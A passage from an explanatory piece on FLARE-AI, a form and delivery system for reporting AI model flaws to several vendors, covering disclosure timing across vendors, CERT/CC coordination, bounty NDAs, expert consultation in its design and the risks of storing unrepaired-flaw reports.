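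The three vendors may also want different delays before publication. If one reduces the problem in a week and another asks for six months, a tester who publishes after the first repair exposes the slower company's users. FLARE-AI delivers the report but doesn't set a common date. CERT/CC could help the parties agree on one, as it does for software, so a tester with a serious finding would be wise to send the report there too.

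A tester bound by a bounty NDA would need permission for the last two steps, so most of the benefit goes to people who find flaws independently or whose agreements allow them to warn others.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The security researchers among them tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options, which the form's developers then fixed. This is good evidence that people can complete the form, but not that vendors will act on the reports.

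FLARE-AI has a public demonstration version, and several organisations have committed to connect their own systems to it. Its developers haven't reported how many live submissions it has delivered or whether any led to a repair. They acknowledge that smaller companies may find it harder to connect, and that any system that gathers reports of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by keeping no central copies, but this also means that if all three vendors ignore the inspector story, the tester's download may be the only copy outside their control.
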